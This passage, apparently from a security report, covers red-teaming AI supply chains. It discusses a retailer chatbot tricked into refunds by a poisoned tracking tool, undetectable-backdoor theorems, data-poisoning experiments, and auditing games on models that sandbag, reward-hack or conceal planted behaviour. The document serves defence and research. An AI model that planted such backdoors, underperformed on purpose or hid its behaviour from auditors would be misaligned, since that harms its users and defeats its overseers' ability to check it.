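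This usually produces more candidate attacks than the team has time for. In the institute's method, people narrow the list in a series of discussions. Someone with experience of attacks points out weak areas, data scientists and security staff judge whether an attack would work and how far the damage would spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business. The team keeps the scenarios that are likely to succeed or would do the most harm. It can't get these judgements from ATLAS or use the framework's maturity levels in their place.

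The institute distinguishes a *risk scenario*, which describes what could go wrong and the harm it would cause, from an *attack scenario*, which describes the attacker's route and methods. One risk can have several attack scenarios. For example, a chatbot might refund orders that never existed because of a tampered tracking tool, a backdoored model or a customer's persuasive message, and each cause would need a different fix.

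### Agreeing the limits

Rules of engagement matter more in supply-chain tests than in most others because so much of the system belongs to other organisations. The retailer can authorise an attack on its own chatbot but not on the courier's servers or a model hub. The institute tells teams to comply with outside services' terms of use, to ask providers for logs, and not to flood commercial services with queries.

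A red team can avoid much of this by playing the hostile supplier itself. The OWASP AI Exchange includes substituted models and tampered tools among its supply-chain scenarios for agents. The retailer's team could connect the chatbot to its own imitation of the tracking service, without touching the real courier's systems. This would show how the chatbot responds to a hostile supplier, but not how easily someone could compromise the courier.

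The parties also have to agree on where to test. The live system gives the most realistic results, but a test could disrupt service or, if the chatbot learns from its conversations, leave bad data behind. A separate copy is safer but may behave differently. The institute also asks how far the team should go. The team can point out that an attack looks possible, collect evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. For an open-source package with a known flaw, checking the version number may be enough.

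OWASP also lists approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and a way to restore the system among the things to settle. The institute wants agreed criteria for stopping the exercise and warns that a real attack could happen during the test. If the retailer's security staff assumed that every alarm that week came from the red team, they could miss a real intruder.

### Testing and recording

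The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that the defences work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise the team can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. It also advises testing the controls on tools separately from the language model, by sending requests directly to the part of the system that grants or refuses access. A prompt injection may get around the refund limit if it exists only in the chatbot's instructions, but the chatbot's behaviour matters much less if the payment system enforces the limit.

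Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single attempt shows little. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, point out that this rate belongs to one session and may not recur in the next, and they suggest repeating the test to get a rough benchmark. They also argue that the attacks must fit the application. A banking chatbot's score on questions unrelated to banking is weak evidence of its security in that role, and comparing two different applications by success rate alone could mislead.

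Many supply-chain findings are yes-or-no results that don't need a rate, such as whether a registry accepts an upload from a stranger or whether a package has the vulnerable version number. A report on the retailer's chatbot would contain both rates and yes-or-no results, and averaging them into one score would make no sense.

Automated tools can run far more attacks than people can, and Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. OWASP still wants people to review the results, because tools vary widely in how well they judge whether an attack worked. Passing most of a tool's tests does not make a model secure, and failing them may only mean that the tests were a poor match for that model.

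For each finding, OWASP asks for the test case, the evidence, the impact and a recommended repair, with a severity from low to critical. The team can then add the ATLAS technique. A record from the retailer's test might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The team's imitation of the parcel-tracking tool |
| Technique | ATLAS: AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in the tool's responses |
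| Adversary | Someone who controls the courier's tool but has no access to the retailer's network |
| Result | The chatbot issued an unjustified refund in 3 of 20 runs |
| Evidence | Logs of all 20 runs, with model and tool versions |
| Severity | High |
| Repair | Make the payment system check each refund against the order database |
| Not tested | Tampering with the tool's definition or code |

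The technique name lets the retailer look up mitigations in ATLAS and compare the finding with last year's. A person decides how severe the finding is. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange advises the team to consider how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A refund may be hard to recover, so 3 successes in 20 attempts could still justify a high rating.

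### Repairs and repeat tests

OWASP notes that the defenders, not the red team, usually make the repairs. Its list of activities then includes a retest and a second report. A repair can fail or stop only the exact input the testers used, so the retest should include variations on the attack.

OWASP has since published a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page describes as an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, reported in July that the first version was open for public comment. NeuralTrust says the last phase turns each successful attack into a regression test, a check that runs automatically when the developers change the software, and pairs the attack with a way to detect it.

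Regression tests suit supply chains because components change after the red team has left. Inspecting the fake Postmark tool at adoption would have found nothing wrong, but a test run at every update to check where outgoing messages went could have caught the later change. A test that checked only whether emails reached their intended recipients would have passed the malicious version. Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that red teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application. For the retailer, a new base model or tool should count as a structural change.

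### Joining ATLAS to ATT&CK

An attack that begins with an AI component often continues through ordinary computers. Teams therefore describe the AI part with ATLAS techniques and the rest with ATT&CK techniques. MITRE makes this easier by storing ATT&CK reference numbers in the ATLAS data file. For example, ATLAS's Credential Access tactic has the number TA0006, so security staff can find the same tactic in the tools they already use for network attacks. The two tactics specific to AI have no such number, and a report written only in ATT&CK's terms would have no obvious category for them.

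The ATLAS case study *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* shows how the two fit together. In 2023 a security researcher registered accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real organisations. Employees believed the accounts were official, asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. The researcher also demonstrated that malware in a replaced model could give access to a victim's environment, and searched that environment for passwords and keys.

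ATLAS better describes the first half, in which the researcher obtained the models and tampered with one. ATT&CK better describes the second half, with its remote-control channel and search for credentials, which any network defender would recognize. Network staff might not learn what to watch for from the ATLAS half alone, and the people who manage the company's models might never learn from the ATT&CK half alone that colleagues had uploaded those models to an impostor.

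*Towards Secure MLOps* combines the two catalogues in the same way and adds OWASP's top-ten list to cover gaps in ATLAS. But every extra framework means more labelling, so ATLAS and ATT&CK are probably enough for a small team.

### A worked example: the exposed container registries

AML.CS0028, the case study that supports ATLAS's Container Registry entry, breaks an attack into nine steps. Trend Micro researchers found 8,000 exposed registries, about 70% of them writable. They also downloaded over 20,000 container images without logging in and found 1,453 different AI models inside.

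The table follows MITRE's order and merges two adjacent steps. The controls are inferences from the steps and do not come from MITRE's record.

| Tactic | What the researchers did, or an attacker could do | Control that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researchers found the registries with search tools | Keep private registries off the public internet |
| Initial Access | Researchers downloaded images without logging in | Require a login for downloads |
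| Discovery | Researchers found models inside the images | Store models separately, with tighter access |
| AI Model Access | Researchers had full access to the models, including some for face and ID recognition | Encrypt the models and keep the keys elsewhere |
| Impact | An attacker could keep the models as stolen property | None once the attacker has a readable copy |
| Persistence (two steps) | An attacker could change a model's parameters or its architecture | None, since the attacker can work on a private copy |
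| Initial Access | An attacker could upload the altered image under the original name, and an automated system could install it | Refuse uploads from outsiders; check a signature before installing |
| Impact | The altered model could misclassify what it sees | Test each new version before using it |

Initial Access appears twice because the attacker first gets into the registry and then gets the altered model into the victim's working system. Requiring a login for both downloads and uploads is the best single control because it blocks both steps. A signature check wouldn't stop theft, but it would still protect the victim if an attacker had stolen a registry password. The attacker could upload the altered image but couldn't sign it as the developer unless the signing key had also leaked.

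Trend Micro's announcement leaves some doubt about whether anyone carried out the whole attack. It says the case study draws on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but elsewhere describes how a compromise *could* poison a model. MITRE files the case as an exercise and names Trend Micro's research team as the actor. In MITRE's record, the researchers carry out only the first four of the nine steps. The other five describe what an adversary could do, and none involves poisoned training data. The case is therefore good evidence that the registries were open, but only weakly supports the claim that anyone has used one to tamper with a model.

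MITRE dates the case to September 2023, but Trend Micro describes the 8,000 registries as double the number observed in 2023, so the count was probably made after that date. Neither reports how many models were in writable registries, which is the figure that matters most for tampering.

A red team working for one registry's owner would not need to repeat the whole exercise. Under the institute's scheme of confirmation levels, it could stop after showing that a stranger can download one image and upload one harmless file. The fix is ordinary access control. These registries illustrate OWASP's warning that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation without the basics of secure software development.

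### Replaying attacks automatically

Threat emulation means repeating the recorded behaviour of attackers against a system to see whether its defences detect and respond to it. MITRE's Caldera software automates this for ordinary networks. If Caldera could also automate the attacks catalogued in ATLAS, a team could replay one after every major change to a system without planning a new exercise each time.

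Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the Secure AI project had produced guidance on emulating AI threats and a structure for the playbooks that describe each replay. The project had also written code for the first chatbot scenarios so that users can swap in different models. The code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions. MITRE planned to release an initial set of code through ATLAS's GitHub site, connect it to Caldera through new plugins, and continue the work in the project's next phase.

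Supply-chain attacks will probably be harder to replay than chatbot scenarios, which need a chatbot and some text. The registry attack needs a registry, a model and an automated system that installs updates, all safe to tamper with. Trend Micro points out that its case study uses ATLAS's structured data format, which existing tools can read, and that defenders can simulate the scenario. But the file describes the steps in sentences rather than commands, so someone still has to turn them into software. For the five hypothetical steps, that person would have to invent details that nobody has observed.

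### Does a catalogue turn testing into a checklist?

Testers, like managers, may mistake a filled-in matrix for proof of security. They may work down the list, tick each technique and stop. The danger is greater when the tests run automatically, because rerunning last year's attacks takes almost no effort and inventing new ones takes skilled people time.

Defenders of frameworks reply that a catalogue sets a minimum standard and gives people a shared language. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, says that in its experience teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise when they lack a shared vocabulary. This is an impression from its own work, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. If the retailer's data scientists say "bad data" and its security staff say "integrity issue", each group may assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

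The argument for using a framework as a minimum set of checks is stronger, and the open registries support it. Finding them took no creativity. Thousands of organisations had left registries open, a mistake that even a short checklist would have covered, and a red team that skipped the checklist to try cleverer attacks might well have missed it.

A minimum set of tests doesn't help find attacks that depend on the details of one system, such as a delivery note that leads to a refund. OWASP describes its lists of tests as concise techniques for teams to select and adapt, not as full methods. The retailer could require its red team to test an agreed minimum of ATLAS techniques and reserve part of the budget, perhaps a third, for attacks that appear on no list. The report should then present the two sets of results separately, because only the first has a known total to measure coverage against.

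## What theory says testing can and cannot show

Suppose a red team sends the retailer's chatbot 3,000 messages and it never approves a refund it should have refused. A simple formula gives the strength of that result as evidence that ordinary mistakes are rare. The result is much weaker evidence that there is no backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that in some cases no feasible amount of testing would reveal one.

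### The value of a clean result

If a chatbot fails on a share p of messages, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that has run n tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 patients all survive a new operation can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 10%.

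*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail up to 0.57% of the time. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score. Cutting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or nearly 30,000 for a model that fails on one in 10,000.

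Testing can give strong evidence that the chatbot does not fail often. If it failed on 1% of messages, 520 tests would turn up about five failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.5%. Testing cannot establish that nobody could ever make the chatbot fail, even if 3,000 tests turn up no failures, but one failure that the team can reproduce is enough to show that somebody could. For this question, programmers are right to say that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

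The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and red-team prompts often aren't, because testers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording. If the 3,000 messages were 120 templates with 25 variations each, and the results within a template were even mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), they would be equivalent to about 880 independent tests under Kaur's correction. The bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

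A skilled tester who adapts each message to the last reply is a more extreme case. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, but that one trial can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that looks for a one-in-1,000 failure. These figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its own by trying its methods on a model known to have the flaw, which in supply-chain work means a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them.

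Published zeros can also be hard to interpret because developers count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula, and a "0%" reported without further detail may be a small number rounded down.

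### A trigger that tests almost never hit

The 3/n bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the red team took its 3,000 messages at random from last year's chat logs, the bound applies to messages like those. It doesn't cover a customer who knows the trigger, because he will type it deliberately and the chatbot will fail every time.

If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary message in a billion, the 3,000 tests have about a three-in-a-million chance of including it. Three million tests would raise that chance to only 0.3%. The red team's claim that fewer than one message in 1,000 causes a bad refund would still be true, but it would offer no protection against the attacker.

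The Multics team's password-protected trap door had the same advantage over testers. A password of 12 random lower-case letters has about 95 quadrillion possible values, so a machine making a million guesses a second would need some 3,000 years to try them all. Testers of AI models can often do better than blind guessing, because a model's answers or parameters may give hints about what triggers its hidden behaviour. The theoretical question is whether an attacker could remove every useful hint.

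### The undetectability theorems

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by altering a few insignificant details, and it could sell this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but random spot checks will miss behaviour that appears only on very rare inputs.

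A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time, which no real tester has, might still tell the two models apart.

Their black-box theorem applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". It assumes, as nearly all modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If they do, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version of the model, and nobody without the trainer's secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the two versions differ. The argument relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder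 of a secret key can produce, so finding such an input would be as hard as forging a signature.

Someone who can look inside the model might notice unexplained machinery for checking signatures, even if they couldn't trigger this backdoor. A buyer could reject the model on that basis without knowing what the machinery did.

The white-box theorem rules out this option, but for far fewer models. Even a tester who sees the training data and every parameter cannot distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. An efficient test could tell the replacements from real random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

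| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| White-box | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a planted cluster in a random network is hard |

Random Fourier features and ReLU are two ways a network can transform its inputs. The white-box theorem does not apply to the language model in the retailer's chatbot, because that model has many layers and its developer trained all of them.

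### Attempts to reach larger models

Several researchers have tried to close this gap. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a broad class of neural networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this method as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, in this result, even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs. A buyer who found such a program in a downloaded chatbot would have good reason to be suspicious.

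Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Even an inspector with white-box access cannot efficiently find an input that triggers one. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), however, the construction is not fully undetectable to that inspector, who might still be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, as with the signature-based one.

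Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability so far. In their setting, backdoored and honestly trained models are statistically so similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The proof covers deep networks only if the first layer is random and stays fixed, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike the bank's backdoor, theirs lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help to get something past a filter.

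Other work has moved from proof towards practice. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the black-box method to image classification and reports that checking the signatures takes significant computation. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of the two white-box cases. Two papers from May 2026 extend white-box methods to trained image classifiers. None of these papers demonstrates a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

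### Which attackers can use these results

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or edits the finished model. Someone who uploads an altered model to a hub can do that, but a contractor who slips bad conversations into the data vendor's files cannot. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows why this difference matters.

Kaneko considers attackers whose secret reaches the model only through the labels in poisoned training data, meaning which examples carry the malicious answer. The backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model, and the backdoor fails.

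Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this prediction. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When Kaneko chose a rule that is very hard to learn from examples, both accuracies stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

This offers only limited reassurance, because the defender needs a representative set of triggers to learn from and the retailer has none before an attack. An automated search of the backdoored model found good enough examples for the simpler rules that Kaneko tried, but mostly failed for the most complex one. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the text of the training examples around a secret key. For the poisoning it does cover, the proof shows that the attacker has no cryptographic protection, but not that a red team would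 notice the poisoning.

The undetectability theorems prove that some backdoors exist which no efficient tester can find, but they don't show that criminals build them or that ordinary backdoors are hard to detect. The malware that real attackers have put in model files needs no cryptography. The proofs rule out an efficient test that catches every backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

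One of the undetectable white-box backdoors, the version based on lattice problems, may give the holder of its key no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than inputs made with the key.

### Defending without finding the backdoor

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to make any backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

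Their example is an addition program that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add two numbers, the user picks a random number, has the program add it to one and subtract it from the other, and then has the program sum the two results, so that the random number cancels out. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. If an attacker had rigged the program to fail on one particular sum, the user would hardly ever ask it for that sum directly.

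The method works because addition has a regular structure, so the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. For tasks with no such structure, it proves that cleaning a model through black-box queries is no easier than training a new one. Deciding whether a customer's complaint justifies a refund is surely closer to these unstructured tasks, and nobody knows how to work out the answer to a given message from the answers to random ones.

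In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task. The defender sees one input as it arrives and has to say whether it is the trigger, rather than judging the model in advance. The retailer could do this with a monitor that checks each message before the chatbot acts on it.

With unlimited computing power, this defender can win if the backdoor changes a small enough share of the model's answers. The defender trains several substitute models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and lets them vote on the new input. Most of the samples miss the backdoor, so a disagreement between the vote and the suspect model suggests that the input contains a trigger. A rare trigger is therefore easier for this defender to detect, even though an ordinary tester is unlikely to hit it. The share of changed answers must be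 well below one divided by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible combination.

With realistic computing power, the results depend on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any type of model that is efficiently learnable from examples. They also found a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender rejects any input that leads through an unusually long series. But for general programs of moderate size, they prove that obfuscation can defeat every efficient defender.

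Even the positive results assume that the attacker must accept a trigger chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would win the game too easily. Real attackers don't face this restriction. The monitor is still a good idea for the retailer, but these proofs don't guarantee that it would work.

Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that this protects only against changes smaller than the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but further training with the standard method doesn't change it. The retailer would probably notice this, since its chatbot would never learn the company's policies. A backdoor that survived while the rest of the model kept learning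 would be more worrying, but the proof doesn't show whether that is possible.

### What control over training adds

These difficulties all arise because the buyer receives a finished model and has to work out what its maker did. A buyer who controls or can verify the training knows more than any test of the outputs could reveal. Christiano and colleagues note that someone with the secret used to build their obfuscated backdoor could find it easily. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might reveal what is hidden in the finished model.

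Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a formal version of this, in which the company that trains the model also supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Their white-box result shows that this proof is not enough, because the company could follow the algorithm exactly and still plant a backdoor through its choice of random numbers. The buyer therefore has to supply those numbers, demand proof that they are random, or get them from several parties, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proofs takes considerably more work than the training alone. The scheme also suits a buyer who only needs computing power, not one who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

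The retailer is mostly in the second position. It can't verify how the developer trained its base model, and the developer is unlikely to let it choose the random numbers. A provenance check at least rules out an altered copy uploaded by an impostor, however well the backdoor is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. Only the real trainer could produce the hidden pair of inputs, and anyone could check the pair with two queries.

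Fine-tuning is different, because the retailer can do it on its own machines with data it has kept records of. It then has one fewer supplier to trust, though it must still trust the vendor who sold it the conversations. Against the remaining risk, the payment system's own check on refunds is a better safeguard than more test messages, because the check works even if nobody finds the trigger.

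## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors

Nobody can count the backdoors that testers miss in real models, because a missed backdoor leaves no record. Researchers therefore plant flaws themselves and test whether later training removes them or other people can find them. Kaur wanted laboratories to publish how often their tests succeed against models known to be bad, and these experiments come closest to providing that figure.

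### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. Under that assumption, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text to supply even 0.1% of their training data.

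Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the assumption with 72 models trained from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among others, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, and gave larger models more clean text. A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the text for the largest models.

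The backdoor was close to harmless, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, by checking how unpredictable the model's text became. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, rather than writing enough of it.

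Fine-tuning is the more likely route for an attack on the retailer. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used open models of up to 8 billion parameters, poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples about refusals (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. One contractor at the data vendor could easily write that many poisoned examples.

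Checking the vendor's conversations one at a time may not reveal the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model learn which feature goes with the bad behaviour. If the retailer wanted to test a suspicious batch by training a trial model, it would therefore need to use the full dataset, not just the batch.

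### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then put the models through safety training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. They also point out that Hubinger's team did not plant them during pretraining. An attacker who can only put text on the web has to plant a backdoor during pretraining and cannot control the training that follows.

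Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this harder case. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. Success depended heavily on the model's size and on the kind of trigger:

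| Parameters | Success with the more effective trigger | Success with the less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A test prompt counts as a success here if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. This measure suits an attacker who can try many times, but the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The rate barely changed during post-training, rising from 92.0% after the first stage to 92.7%. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

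This backdoor is far more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but it required far more poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplies 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the earlier study. The largest model still ran the command some of the time with roughly 500,000 poisoned tokens, but 250 documents is a poor estimate of what an attacker would need for a dangerous and reliable backdoor in a finished agent. The largest agent had only 4 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether success keeps rising in much larger models.

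In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, further training on clean preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) deactivated a backdoor planted through fine-tuning. Both studies took their preference data from the same public collection, which trains models away from harmful answers, so the planted behaviour may explain the difference. The deactivated backdoor had made models answer harmful requests, which the data discourages, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor made agents run a command, which the data doesn't cover. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in other ways too. If it is right, fine-tuning the retailer's chatbot on tone would leave a refund backdoor intact, but fine-tuning it on many correctly refused refunds might weaken it.

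Removing parts of the model is no better as a general way to eliminate backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they removed half of the attention heads (components that relate parts of the input to each other), the success rate of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that turn a model's tone negative were harder to remove. They succeeded more often after the researchers had removed 90% of the model, even though its knowledge score was then no better than guessing.

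### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group investigates without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential game with four teams in March 2025. The hidden behaviour was reward hacking, meaning the model exploited errors in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Only the team without access to the model's parameters and training data failed.

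This suggests that access helps, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used one model and had only one team without access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. A hidden tendency is also easier to find by chance than a backdoor, because it can affect answers to ordinary questions.

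*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign. The red team was allowed to give any of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

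The investigators had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They identified one of the two underperforming models but wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They found the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

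Training was nevertheless the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also improved some benign models, so it was better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. In a practice game where the red team made little effort to deceive, simple black-box methods mostly worked.

A password-locked model performs poorly until someone supplies the secret input, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until then. The investigators could therefore see the poor performance in every test, but they could not tell whether it was deliberate or reflected a lack of ability. With the retailer's refund backdoor, they would have seen nothing unusual without the trigger.

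Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. Their AuditBench contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many different openings to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

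Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools and sometimes worse than plain chat. On the models that were hardest to audit, 9 of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's success rate. This was partly because the agent often ignored a useful tool, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A more capable agent, or a person, might use the same tools more effectively.

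One of the 14 behaviours is more like a backdoor than the others because it appears only with certain users. The model gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. On the easier versions, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, a trace of its training that let the agent find the condition without guessing.

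AuditBench does not measure a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always submitted guesses. This is a serious gap, given that investigators in the UK game suspected every benign model.

### Scanners and their false alarms

People can't spend 160 hours checking every upload to a model hub, so the hub would need an automatic scanner. The largest effort to build one was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

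*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are fainter in larger models. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, such as from image recognition to language.

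The executive summary gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate. A single rate might not mean much anyway, because the programme found that models also develop "natural trojans". A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and an attacker could exploit this as if somebody had planted it. A scanner that flags such a model has detected a real weakness, even though nobody sabotaged the model. Reese and colleagues also regard removal as unsolved, since a defender who finds a backdoor and treats the model still can't be sure that it is clean.

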